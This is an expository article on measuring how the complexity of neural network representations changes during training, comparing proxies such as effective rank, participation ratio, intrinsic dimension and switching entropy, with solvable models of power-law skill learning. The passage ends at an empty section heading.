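# How the complexity of a neural network's representations changes during training

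## What is being measured, and the two readings of its growth

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an input in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule and outputs a new list. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data. As the weights change, the same input produces different lists inside the network. Researchers measure how rich those lists are at successive points in training, and ask what law the richness follows and whether its growth falls into distinct periods.

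A layer's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers, called activations, that the layer produces for that input. If a layer has 2,048 activations, each input is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and ten thousand inputs form a cloud of points. The cloud may stretch along a handful of directions and be nearly flat in all the others, or it may spread along hundreds. *Representational complexity* means the richness of a network's representations by some stated measure. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so they compute a proxy, a quantity that stands for complexity, and the measured complexity often depends on which proxy they choose.

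A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it has a representation, which is a vector, for every token at every layer. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer's representation of the last token in each text. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that vector, which can depend on every earlier token.

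Training overwrites the network's weights at every step. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at a given step, which you can load to run the network as it was then.

### Why look inside when the loss falls smoothly

For most of a training run, the loss declines along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. But the loss is an average over all the data, and an average can be smooth even when its parts are not. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the loss on held-out text measures how much a model improves with more computation, but not which skills it acquires or in what order.

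If a network learns a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, the loss on the examples that need each skill drops in an S-shaped curve, while the average loss slopes gently downward and shows no single drop. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these hidden drops in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the digit positions. When they then split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, they could also separate out the skill of carrying a digit. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that in ordinary text, too, the loss on a given token in its context tends to fall within a limited stretch of training, at widely different times for different tokens. The paper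 displays fifty curves chosen for their strong signal, so they are better evidence that such drops occur throughout training than of how much of the total loss the drops account for.

Both studies divide the loss into finer parts. The other approach is to measure the representations themselves, which need not change in step with the loss. Li and colleagues found that the loss of large language models fell almost without interruption while the spread of their representations shrank, grew and shrank again.

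Another hope is to explain the loss curve itself. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) proposes that performance improves predictably because structure inside the network changes predictably. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small networks, each with about 142,000 weights, to predict sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The ideal beliefs about the hidden state can be calculated for this process, so he could measure how accurately a linear readout recovered them from the last layer's activations. Over 10 million steps, the excess prediction loss and the readout error declined together. He claims only a correlation, and the readout error measures a representation's accuracy against a known target, not its complexity.

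### Power laws and log-log plots

Both of his curves fell roughly as power laws. A *power law* is a relation of the form y = A·t^p, where A and p are constants and t is the number of training steps in this case. When y is a proxy for complexity, p is its growth exponent.

If A = 2 and p = 0.5, the proxy is 20 at step 100, about 63 at step 1,000 and 200 at step 10,000. Every tenfold increase in steps multiplies it by about 3.16. The same law holds throughout, but on ordinary axes the curve climbs steeply at first and then more slowly, which a reader could easily mistake for a fast period followed by a separate slow one. On a *log-log plot*, where equal distances along either axis stand for equal factors, the three points lie on a straight line, because log y = log A + p·log t. The slope of the line is the exponent, 0.5.

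A curve that looks straight on a log-log plot may not follow a power law. A proxy that went from 20 to 110 to 200 over the same steps would add a constant 90 per tenfold increase, which is logarithmic growth and bends on a log-log plot. But it shares both endpoints with the power law, and noisy data over a short range may not be enough to tell them apart. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, fitted a falling power law to the statistical dependence among the neurons of an image classifier. Their line looks convincingly straight, but training lasted 100 passes through the data, which covers only two factors of ten. A trend that looks straight may also not continue in a longer run. When Farrugia-Roberts continued one of his experiments to 100 million steps, the readout error stopped falling somewhere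 past 10 million, turned upward and seemed to level off. He also notes that if his curves are power laws at all, each appears to have several regimes with different exponents.

### Stages, changes of speed, and rise and fall

The *stage reading* is that a training run passes through periods that differ from the ones before and after in what the network learns or how it represents it. The *change-of-speed reading* is that the network follows a single course of learning, faster at some times than at others. If a position s along that course completely determines the representations, a change of speed alters only how s advances with the training step. A suitable stretching of the time axis would therefore remove a change of speed, but no stretching would remove a stage.

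Whether growth happens in stages is a separate question from whether it follows a power law. Many abrupt gains, suitably spread out in time, can add up to a smooth power law. A sharp bend in a curve may only reflect a change in the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step.

Janik and Witaszczyk plotted two proxies for complexity against each other, with a point for each saved epoch. One is based on how neurons switch on and off, and the other is the effective dimension of the representations. In the topmost layers, the switching measure rose fastest at first, while dimension rose only moderately. Then both rose, dimension much more strongly. Because neither axis is time, a slowdown alone could not produce this turn in the path. Janik and Witaszczyk call the two parts distinct stages, but a sceptic could still describe the path as one continuous curve, since a turn does not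 by itself establish a boundary between stages.

Both readings can also hold in one set of experiments, depending on what one compares. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models on the same text samples in four orders: at random, by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. For their smallest models, they computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states and estimates the transitions between them. The same states and transitions described all four orders, but the time training stayed in each state differed. Sorting by frequency prolonged one state, and sorting by age of acquisition or verb variety prolonged a later one. Elgaar and Amiri reason that if the orders had led to truly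 different courses of learning, each would have needed its own pattern of transitions.

That is good evidence that reordering the data mostly changed the speed, but weaker evidence that training has five stages. Elgaar and Amiri chose five states to match an earlier study of similar runs, and a model with five states will divide even a perfectly gradual run into segments.

Complexity may both rise and fall during training, although both readings are usually stated as if it only grows. Li and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance of the representations, in two families of language models. It collapsed in a short opening period, expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted while performance on several tasks kept improving. A single power law either only rises or only falls, so on this measure it could describe at most part of the run.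 The change-of-speed reading is still possible, since complexity may rise and then fall along a single course, but the level of complexity would no longer measure progress.

### From checkpoints to a curve

Researchers usually fix a set of inputs, run every checkpoint on them to collect the representations, compute a proxy from each collection, and plot the proxy against the training step. Li and colleagues used texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and needed about 10,000 samples. A small sample can badly distort the measurement because 100 representations, once centred on their mean, can vary in at most 99 directions, however wide the layer is.

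The inputs must be the same at every checkpoint because the proxy depends on them as well as on the weights. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) states this dependence exactly for a linear network with a single weight matrix W. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the evaluation inputs, the effective rank of the representations equals that of WΣ^(1/2). Changing the inputs between checkpoints could therefore change the proxy even if the weights stayed the same.

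How much the curve can show depends on when the checkpoints were saved. Many studies of language models use Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite that the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of work. It contains models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two versions of the same text collection, with the data in the same order for every size. Each of the 16 models has 154 published checkpoints: one at step 0 (before training), ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens.

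| Training steps | Checkpoints | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | start of training |
| 1 to 9 | 4 | doubling |
| 10 to 99 | 3 | doubling |
| 100 to 999 | 3 | doubling |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 9 | every 1,000 steps |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 90 | every 1,000 steps |
| 100,000 to 143,000 | 44 | every 1,000 steps |

On a logarithmic time axis, the checkpoints are crowded into the late part of the run, with few covering the early part. Step 0 cannot appear on this axis. If a researcher fits a line to the remaining checkpoints with equal weight, the 134 from step 10,000 onward dominate the result, although they span little more than a factor of ten in time.

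The sparsely sampled part of training matters because some of the most dramatic changes happen there. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 96 fixed documents and measured how often the state of the deeper layers fell in a region that well-trained models occupy. The share rose from almost zero at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512, which they interpret as a phase transition. Pythia has no checkpoint between those two steps, during which the model processed some 537 million tokens, so we can't tell from the released weights whether the change took ten steps or all 256. Farrugia-Roberts used networks small enough to retrain at will, and could therefore measure each of the first 1,000 steps and about 100 points per factor of ten after that.

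The opening collapse that Li and colleagues describe is also hard to interpret because it happens while the learning rate is still ramping up. The experimenter is therefore changing the speed of learning just when a stage may be ending.

### Representations, weights and functions

Researchers apply the word complexity to three different things: the representations, which exist only once the network is given inputs; the weights, treated simply as a large collection of numbers; and the function the network computes from inputs to outputs, which many different settings of the weights can share. The number of parameters is a separate quantity that stays fixed during training, and Janik and Witaszczyk stress that the same architecture can show very different complexity depending on the dataset it has learned.

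The complexity of a network's weights can fall while that of its representations grows. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of nearly all weight matrices fell during training, across several architectures. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates the algorithmic complexity of the weights of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is low when a short description is enough to reproduce them. Random starting weights have high complexity because they have no structure. The estimate fell with training and kept falling after the loss had levelled off. Yet Li and colleagues found that the representations in the same suite of models expanded through a long middle part of training.

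A layer with two inputs shows how the effective rank of the representations can rise while that of the weights falls. Suppose one input has variance 100 and the other has variance 1, and the weights at first pass both through unchanged. The two weights are equal, so their effective rank is 2. Almost all the variance of the output lies in one direction, so the effective rank of the representations is about 1.06. Now suppose training raises the weight on the weak input from 1 to 10. The output then has variance 100 in both directions, and the effective rank of the representations rises to 2. The weights are now unequal, and their effective rank, computed from their squares, drops to about 1.06.

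The complexity of the function is harder to measure, and researchers usually estimate it from the network's activations or weights. Janik and Witaszczyk's switching measure records which neurons are on or off for each input and takes the entropy of those patterns over the dataset. Each pattern across a whole network of this type corresponds to a region of input space where the function is linear, so the measure describes how much the function bends across the data, even though it is computed from activations. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) compresses the weights as far as possible and uses the file size as an upper bound on the information in the learned function. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers unseen ones correctly. The bound rose during memorisation and fell as the network came to generalise. *Grokking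 as Compression* (2023), using a different measure called the linear mapping number, also found a decline between memorisation and generalisation, though on one of its three tasks the number briefly rose again afterwards.

A rise can mean more complexity on one measure and less on another, so the sign of each measure needs checking. Elgaar and Amiri track the "singular entropy" of the weights in a model's output layer, which they define as the distance from a perfectly even spectrum. Singular entropy rises when a few directions come to dominate, whereas effective rank, which is also based on entropy, falls.

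## Measures taken from a network's activations

Most measures of this kind start from a table of a checkpoint's representations, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's d activations. The researcher subtracts each column's average and computes the *covariance matrix*, which records how much each pair of activations varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the representations, and its eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, λ_d are the variances along those directions. The eigenvalues in descending order form the *spectrum*.

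Effective rank, participation ratio and the spectral exponent depend only on the spectrum. Other proxies depend on the distances between points, how neurons switch on and off, or the labels of the inputs. All of these can be computed from activations, in some cases with labels. The local learning coefficient, the compressed size of the weights, probe error and feature counts require the loss, the weights or a second trained model.

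### Effective rank and participation ratio

Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives its share of the variance, p_i. The *effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The *participation ratio* uses squares instead of logarithms:

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

If k directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, both formulas give k. For uneven spectra they give a number between 1 and d, usually not an integer. Multiplying every activation by the same constant changes neither result, because each direction's share of the variance stays the same.

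Names for these measures vary between papers. Li and colleagues call effective rank "RankMe", and Janik and Witaszczyk call it "effective dimension". *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, so a reader comparing two papers has to check the formulas.

The effective rank can rise while the participation ratio falls. Suppose that at one checkpoint two directions each carry half the variance, so both measures equal 2. At a later checkpoint, one direction carries 0.7 of the variance and six others carry 0.05 each. The entropy is now 0.7 × 0.357 + 6 × 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 1.148, so the effective rank is e^1.148 ≈ 3.15, an increase of more than half. The sum of squared shares is 0.49 + 6 × 0.0025 = 0.505, so the participation ratio is 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98, a decrease of 1%. The gap is wider with one share of 0.8 and twenty of 0.01, which give an effective rank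 of 3.00 and a participation ratio of 1.56.

Squaring a small share makes it negligible. In the first example, the six weak directions contribute 78% of the entropy but only 3% of the sum of squares. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures because effective rank is sensitive to the tail of the spectrum and participation ratio to its dominant directions.

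*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports effective rank and participation ratio for the same image features, taken from a layer with 2,048 activations. For a network trained in the usual way on a dataset of medical images, the two measures nearly agree, at 5.2 and 5.0 respectively. On a dataset of rock images, whose variance is spread much more widely, they are 307.9 and 119.9. Training with guidance from a teacher model raises both measures on every dataset listed, but by different factors. On a fashion dataset, effective rank almost triples, from 6.2 to 18.0, while participation ratio grows by about half, from 5.7 to 8.5. Growth exponents fitted to the two measures could therefore differ greatly, even when both measures increase.

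The weak directions are worth measuring only if the network uses them. Li and colleagues tested this on trained language models by deleting directions from the representations and measuring accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.896 with all its directions, 0.893 without the ten strongest, and 0.202 with only those ten. Much of the usable information evidently lies outside the directions that dominate the participation ratio. Effective rank is more sensitive to these weaker directions, which is an advantage when they carry signal but a flaw when they are mostly noise.

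Neither count depends on which directions carry the variance, a limitation that *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) points out for effective rank. If a network replaced every direction it uses with a new one but kept the same shares of variance, both counts would stay the same. The counts also don't measure what information the variance carries. *Style or Content?* (2026) trained classifiers of writing style while varying how much the content of the texts overlapped between styles. Both counts stayed close to 1 at every level of overlap, although information about content became harder to recover from some of the networks.

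### The spectral exponent

In many networks the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law of their rank i, so that λ_i ∝ i^(−α). The constant α is the *spectral exponent*, which researchers estimate from the slope of the spectrum on a log-log plot. A larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, whereas a larger value of either count means that it is spread over more. The spectral exponent is unrelated to the growth exponent, which describes change with training step rather than with the rank of a direction.

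Li and colleagues note that α, unlike effective rank, does not change with the width of the layer. This makes α convenient for comparing models of different sizes. If a spectrum follows the law exactly with α = 1, widening the layer from 100 to 1,000 activations raises the effective rank from about 40 to about 180 and the participation ratio from about 16 to about 34. With α = 2, the effective rank is about 5 and the participation ratio about 2.5 at either width.

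The exponent α can summarise an eigenvalue spectrum only if the spectrum is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If the spectrum bends, α depends on the range of ranks the researcher fits, and a change in α during training may come from one part of the spectrum or from a change in its shape. The first few eigenvalues can also depart from the line and account for much of the variance, but have little effect on a slope fitted to hundreds of others.

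### Intrinsic dimension

The spectrum describes a cloud of points using straight directions, but representations may lie on a curved surface. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so both spectral counts give 2, although one angle is enough to locate each point. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, which is 1 for the circle.

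The usual way to estimate intrinsic dimension is the two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN. For each point, the researcher measures the distance r_1 to its nearest neighbour and r_2 to its second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r_2/r_1. If the points are spread evenly out to the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere within distance r_2. In D dimensions, the volume within a given distance grows as the distance to the power D, so the probability that μ exceeds a value x ≥ 1 is x^(−D). For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

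Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies the method to the internal states of a reasoning model. It sorts the L ratios in ascending order, assigns the j-th the cumulative fraction F_j = j/L, and plots −log(1 − F_j) against log μ_j. The slope of a line fitted through the origin is the estimated dimension.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared TwoNN with a linear count, the number of principal directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. They ran 17-word sentences, built from a template with 12 variable words, through models including Pythia. The intrinsic dimension estimated by TwoNN was on the order of ten regardless of the model's width, while the linear count was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the width.

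Lee and colleagues then shuffled the words within each sentence. The intrinsic dimension of trained models collapsed and the linear count rose, so the two measures ranked the original and shuffled text in opposite orders of complexity. They interpret this to mean that the intrinsic dimension tracks meaning, while the linear count tracks the variety of surface forms. In support, they report that in most of the models the linear count correlated strongly with the compressed file size of the text, and the intrinsic dimension did not. But shuffled sentences are also unlike the training data, so the collapse may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

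In some of their tests, the participation ratio was even lower than the TwoNN estimate. They set the participation ratio aside as implausible, because a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But the participation ratio is not the dimension of a containing space, so it can be lower than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a cloud that varies independently along seven directions has an intrinsic dimension of 7. If one direction has 0.7 of the variance and the other six have 0.05 each, as in the earlier example, its participation ratio is only 1.98.

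Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiment that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations, and looks for other factors that could produce the patterns reported in the literature. The TwoNN estimator is also vulnerable to noise, according to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025). It uses only the smallest distances between points, which small random displacements affect most.

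The size of the neighbourhood can also change what is being measured. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) considers nouns in many contexts, where the representations of one word tend to cluster together. If a point's k nearest neighbours all belong to the same word as the point, the estimate describes how the model varies that word between contexts, but if some belong to other words, it describes the wider space of nouns. If training loosens or tightens the clusters, the same k could measure variation within a word at one checkpoint and the wider space at another, and the estimated dimension would jump even if neither dimension had changed.

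### Patterns of neurons switching on and off

The most common simple neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The switching measure of Janik and Witaszczyk depends only on which of the two happens, with z = 1 for on and z = 0 for off. Their reasoning is that a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one, so what makes the computation complex is the switching. For a layer with C neurons, the entropy of the joint pattern is:

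H(Z_1, …, Z_C) = −Σ p(z_1, …, z_C) log_2 p(z_1, …, z_C)

The result lies between 0 and C bits. It can rise because individual neurons come closer to being on half the time, or because they switch more independently of one another. To isolate the second cause, Janik and Witaszczyk use the *normalised total correlation*, the fraction of the neurons' separate entropies that is lost when they are taken together:

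normalised total correlation = [Σ H(Z_i) − H(Z_1, …, Z_C)] / Σ H(Z_i)

If two neurons are each on for half of the inputs and switch independently, their joint entropy is 2 bits and their normalised total correlation is 0. If they always switch together, the joint entropy is 1 bit and the normalised total correlation is 0.5. A falling value means the layer's neurons are switching more independently. Janik and Witaszczyk fitted a power law to the decline in this quantity.

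A layer in which every neuron is always on has zero entropy, no matter how much its activations vary. Janik and Witaszczyk introduced effective dimension to cover this case. Entropy also cannot distinguish a neuron that is always on from one that is always off, so they separately report the average fraction of inputs for which neurons are on.

A layer of 64 neurons has 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, too many for any dataset to supply their frequencies. Janik and Witaszczyk estimate the entropy with a machine-learning classifier instead of counting, so the classifier's errors carry over into the curve. The method also requires neurons with a definite switching point. The paper suggests a three-valued version for neurons with an S-shaped response but does not explore it.

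### How many neurons hold the label

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure that, unlike those above, depends on what the network is supposed to compute. It is the average number of neurons one must read at the same time to obtain a piece of information about an input's label.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. It does not show how that information is distributed among the neurons. Two neurons may carry the same information redundantly, or they may together carry information that neither reveals alone, as with an encrypted message and its key. Subtracting the neurons' separate mutual informations from their joint mutual information gives only the information available from both together but from neither alone, minus the redundant information.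 *Partial information decomposition* extends information theory by splitting the total into non-overlapping pieces, called atoms, according to which groups of neurons can supply them.

If Π_a is the information in atom a and m_a is the size of the smallest group of neurons that can supply it, Ehrlich and colleagues define *representational complexity* as the weighted average

C = Σ Π_a m_a / Σ Π_a

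The denominator is the total mutual information. C equals 1 if single neurons supply all of this information, and approaches the number of neurons if all of them are needed together. When the label depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is above a threshold, C is 1.89. It is less than 2 because of how Ehrlich and colleagues define redundancy.

The same information can have different values of C depending on how the layer encodes it. For example, four on/off neurons can encode sixteen equally likely labels in binary, which gives a C of 1.67. C is below 4 because fewer than four neurons already give partial information about the label, such as whether its number is odd. With sixteen neurons, one for each label, C drops to 1. The spectral counts rise instead. The binary code has four directions of equal variance and an effective rank of 4, while the sixteen-neuron code has fifteen and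 an effective rank of 15. A network that moved from the first code to the second would therefore become more complex in its geometry, even though its labels became easier to read.

Ehrlich and colleagues compute the exact value only for layers of up to five neurons, because the number of atoms grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. Choosing five neurons at random from a larger layer can give a value that is too low, because it misses combinations of more than five, or too high, because it can treat information as needing a pair when a neuron outside the sample holds it alone. Merging neurons into groups of g is safer, because Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the true value lies between the grouped value and g times that value, but for large groups this range is too wide to be useful.

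The activations must also be discrete. In an ordinary network with continuous activations, the mutual information is either infinite or fixed by the dataset, so Ehrlich and colleagues trained and analysed networks whose neurons have only four or eight output levels.

### Choices that alter a reading

A layer's effective dimension cannot exceed the number of coordinates in each sample. Janik and Witaszczyk studied an image network whose three main blocks have 16, 32 and 64 channels, where a channel is a neuron applied at every position in the image. They treated each position as a separate sample, so the effective dimension in the first block cannot exceed 16. In that block, 10,000 images with 32 by 32 positions each give over ten million samples. If they had treated each whole image as one sample, each sample would have had 16,384 coordinates, and the measurement would also have included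 how activations at different positions vary together.

In a language model, the corresponding choice is which tokens to measure. Li and colleagues use the last token of each text, as do Lee and colleagues. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* pools all tokens for its main analysis but describes separating the prompt, the early and late parts of the response, written reasoning and refusals as more informative. Pooling can raise the measured number of dimensions even if no group of tokens has become more complex. If one group varies only along one direction and another varies by the same amount only along a second, each group has a participation ratio of 1, but the pooled tokens have a participation ratio of 2.

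Averaging creates a subtler problem, which *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses for representations of tokens averaged over many contexts. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves noise that adds roughly the same variance to every direction, and even a little of it distorts the counts. A cloud with variance 1 in ten directions has a participation ratio and an effective rank of 10. If the layer has 1,000 activations and the noise adds 0.01 to the variance in every direction, the participation ratio becomes about 39 and the effective rank about 194.

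This noise is not constant, which matters when comparing checkpoints. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, a token's representation varies more with its context in better models, so the distortion is greater for them. This variance differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs of the models the paper examined. The proposed remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately and compute the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages. Noise that is independent in the two halves then cancels on average.

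Centring, which means subtracting each column's mean, can matter more than anything else. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that without it the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of ten directions and its mean is at a distance of 10 from the origin. Its participation ratio is 10 with centring and about 1.2 without. If the whole cloud drifted away from the origin during training, the uncentred measure would make this look like a collapse in dimensionality. Some language models also develop a few very large activations, which can dominate the spectrum even after centring if they vary between inputs.

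The choice of evaluation data affects both the measured complexity and its trend during training. Janik and Witaszczyk normally use test images, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues normally use training images. When Ehrlich and colleagues compared the two, representational complexity was consistently higher on test images late in training, and the gap was widest for networks that had memorised random labels.

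Li and colleagues report that the order of collapse, expansion and contraction in models with at least a billion parameters holds across different numbers of samples, text lengths, datasets and layers. This is evidence for the pattern of rises and falls, but it isn't enough to establish a growth exponent, because a distortion in the measurement can change how steep the curve is while preserving every rise and fall.

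### Sample size and apparent power laws

Neuroscientists often measure the participation ratio on larger and larger subsets of a recording and report the slope on a log-log plot as a scaling exponent of the neural code. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) shows that this exponent depends on how the subsets are chosen. In one recording of 11,311 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, the exponent was 0.25 when Amin added randomly chosen stimuli, 0.30 when he added stimuli in order of their direction of motion, and 0.35 when he added neighbouring neurons.

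Part of the growth comes from the ceiling that a small sample puts on any dimension count. For n independent samples from a Gaussian distribution whose true participation ratio is D, Amin derives the expected measurement as approximately

measured participation ratio = D(n − 1) / (D + n)

If D = 100, the formula gives about 33 for 50 samples, 50 for 100 samples, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. The log-log slope is 0.6 between 50 and 100 samples, and 0.04 between 1,000 and 10,000. Over a short range, either slope could look like a scaling exponent, although the population and its true dimension have not changed.

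Amin splits each measured exponent into a floor, which is the slope that random subsets of the same sizes produce, and a shift, which is the remainder. In 18 recordings from mice, the exponents for randomly chosen stimuli ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were almost entirely floor, with an average shift of −0.002. The exponent for neighbouring neurons in the first recording was also nearly all floor. The exponent for direction of motion, by contrast, was 0.305, with a floor of 0.065 and a shift of 0.240. Growth with sample size can therefore reflect real structure if each added class of stimuli brings new dimensions, but establishing this requires a comparison with random subsets. Amin found a similar shift in every layer of four Pythia models when he added texts topic by topic.

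These exponents describe growth with the amount of data, not with training time. But by the same formula, having too few samples also distorts a training curve, even when every checkpoint uses the same number. Suppose the true participation ratio follows a power law, rising from 10 to 100 to 1,000 at steps 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With 100 samples per checkpoint, the measured values are about 9, 50 and 90. The hundredfold increase appears tenfold, and the curve flattens on a log-log plot as if learning had slowed. With 10,000 samples, the values are about 10, 99 and 909, and the curve is nearly straight.

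A researcher can therefore test a bend by repeating the measurement with more samples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* presents a corrected estimator of the participation ratio and an extension that also removes the bias caused by noise. Amin's formula does not apply to effective rank, which depends more on the weak directions, but he notes that other statistics of the covariance matrix also have sampling floors.

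### The proxies side by side

| Proxy | Computation | What raises it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the variance shares | Variance spreading, even into many weak directions | Noise in weak directions inflates it |
| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of squared variance shares | Variance evening out among the strongest directions | One dominant direction can mask growth elsewhere; too low with few samples |
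| Spectral exponent | Steepness of the fall of eigenvalues with rank, on a log-log plot | Variance packing into fewer directions (lower complexity) | Meaningful only where the spectrum is close to a power law |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | Ratios of distances to the two nearest neighbours | More independent ways to vary between close neighbours | Sensitive to noise; may not track the true dimension |
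| On/off entropy | Entropy of the joint switching pattern of a layer | Neurons switching more evenly or more independently | Ignores all variation among neurons that stay on |
| Normalised total correlation | Fraction of the neurons' separate entropies lost in the joint entropy | Neurons switching together (less independence) | Depends on a hard-to-estimate joint entropy |
| Representational complexity | Average number of neurons needed together for label information | Label information held only in combinations of neurons | Exact only for about five neurons with discrete outputs |

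## What solvable models predict

Theorists use *solvable models*, networks so simplified that a formula describes their whole training run, to predict the curves against which measurements can be judged. In one well-studied family, a network learns many independent things at different times, and the number it has learned grows as a power law. However, none of the proxies computed from activations counts the things learned, and the models that directly describe the spectrum predict quite different curves.

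### From skill frequencies to a power law

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) study multitask sparse parity, a task from earlier work by Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Each input consists of a part that indicates a skill and a string of random bits, 32 in most of the experiments. Each skill has its own three positions in the string, and the network must tell whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. Skill k appears with frequency p_k proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant, so a few skills are common and most are rare.

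The solvable model's output is a sum with one term per skill. Each term is a built-in function that already computes the right parity, multiplied by two adjustable weights. All that remains to learn is to raise the product of the two weights, the skill's strength R_k, from a small starting value to a target S. No two skills ever apply to the same input, so each strength evolves on its own:

R_k(t) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2ηS·p_k·t))

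Here η is the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. Growth is slow while both are small, speeds up as they grow, and stops when their product reaches the target.

Time and frequency enter the formula only as the product p_k·t. A skill that comes up a quarter as often therefore follows the same curve four times more slowly. If all skills start at the same strength, the learning time of skill k is proportional to 1/p_k, and so to k^(a+1). Turning this around gives the number of skills K that the model has learned by step t:

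K ∝ t^(1/(a+1))

The loss that remains is roughly the total frequency of the skills still to be learned, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory. Adding up k^(−(a+1)) over all k above K gives a sum proportional to K^(−a) when K is large. Substituting the expression for K gives the law for the loss:

loss ∝ t^(−a/(a+1))

With a = 1, the tenth skill takes 100 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth takes 10,000 times as long. A network trained for 100 times as many steps therefore learns 10 times as many skills and has about a tenth of the loss. The table assumes that each skill is either learned or not, and that the number of skills is unlimited.

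| Training time (learning time of skill 1 = 1) | Skills learned | Share of the initial loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.061% |

The first hundredfold increase in time cuts the loss by a factor of only 6.8, the next by 9.6 and the last by almost exactly 10. The loss follows its power law only after the model has learned a fair number of skills, so the early part of the curve bends on a log-log plot even though the model learns in the same way throughout.

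The exponents for the count and the loss, ignoring sign, always add up to 1, so the loss falls faster when the count grows more slowly. With a = 0.5, the number of skills grows as t^(2/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). With a = 2, the number grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−2/3), because the rare skills are so rare that they contribute little to the loss. The laws also require ample training data and enough room for new skills. If the model has room for only N skills, the count stops growing once t is of the order of N^(a+1), and the loss levels off.

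A real network has no built-in parity functions, so it has to learn them. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with a single constant, which they fitted to a network that learned only one skill. The constant slowed the model down 22-fold. They then trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on five skills, with a = 0.6, and the model predicted when each skill would emerge using the same constant. The network took longer than the model to finish learning each skill, because several hidden neurons contribute to one skill and each has its own S-shaped curve. They also trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with a = 0.9. The time each skill took to reach 5% of its target strength grew as k^1.9, as predicted.

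These experiments support the predicted learning times, but five skills are too few to test whether the number learned follows a power law. Nam and colleagues checked the power law for the loss against simulations of the solvable model itself.

### Abrupt steps and a smooth sum

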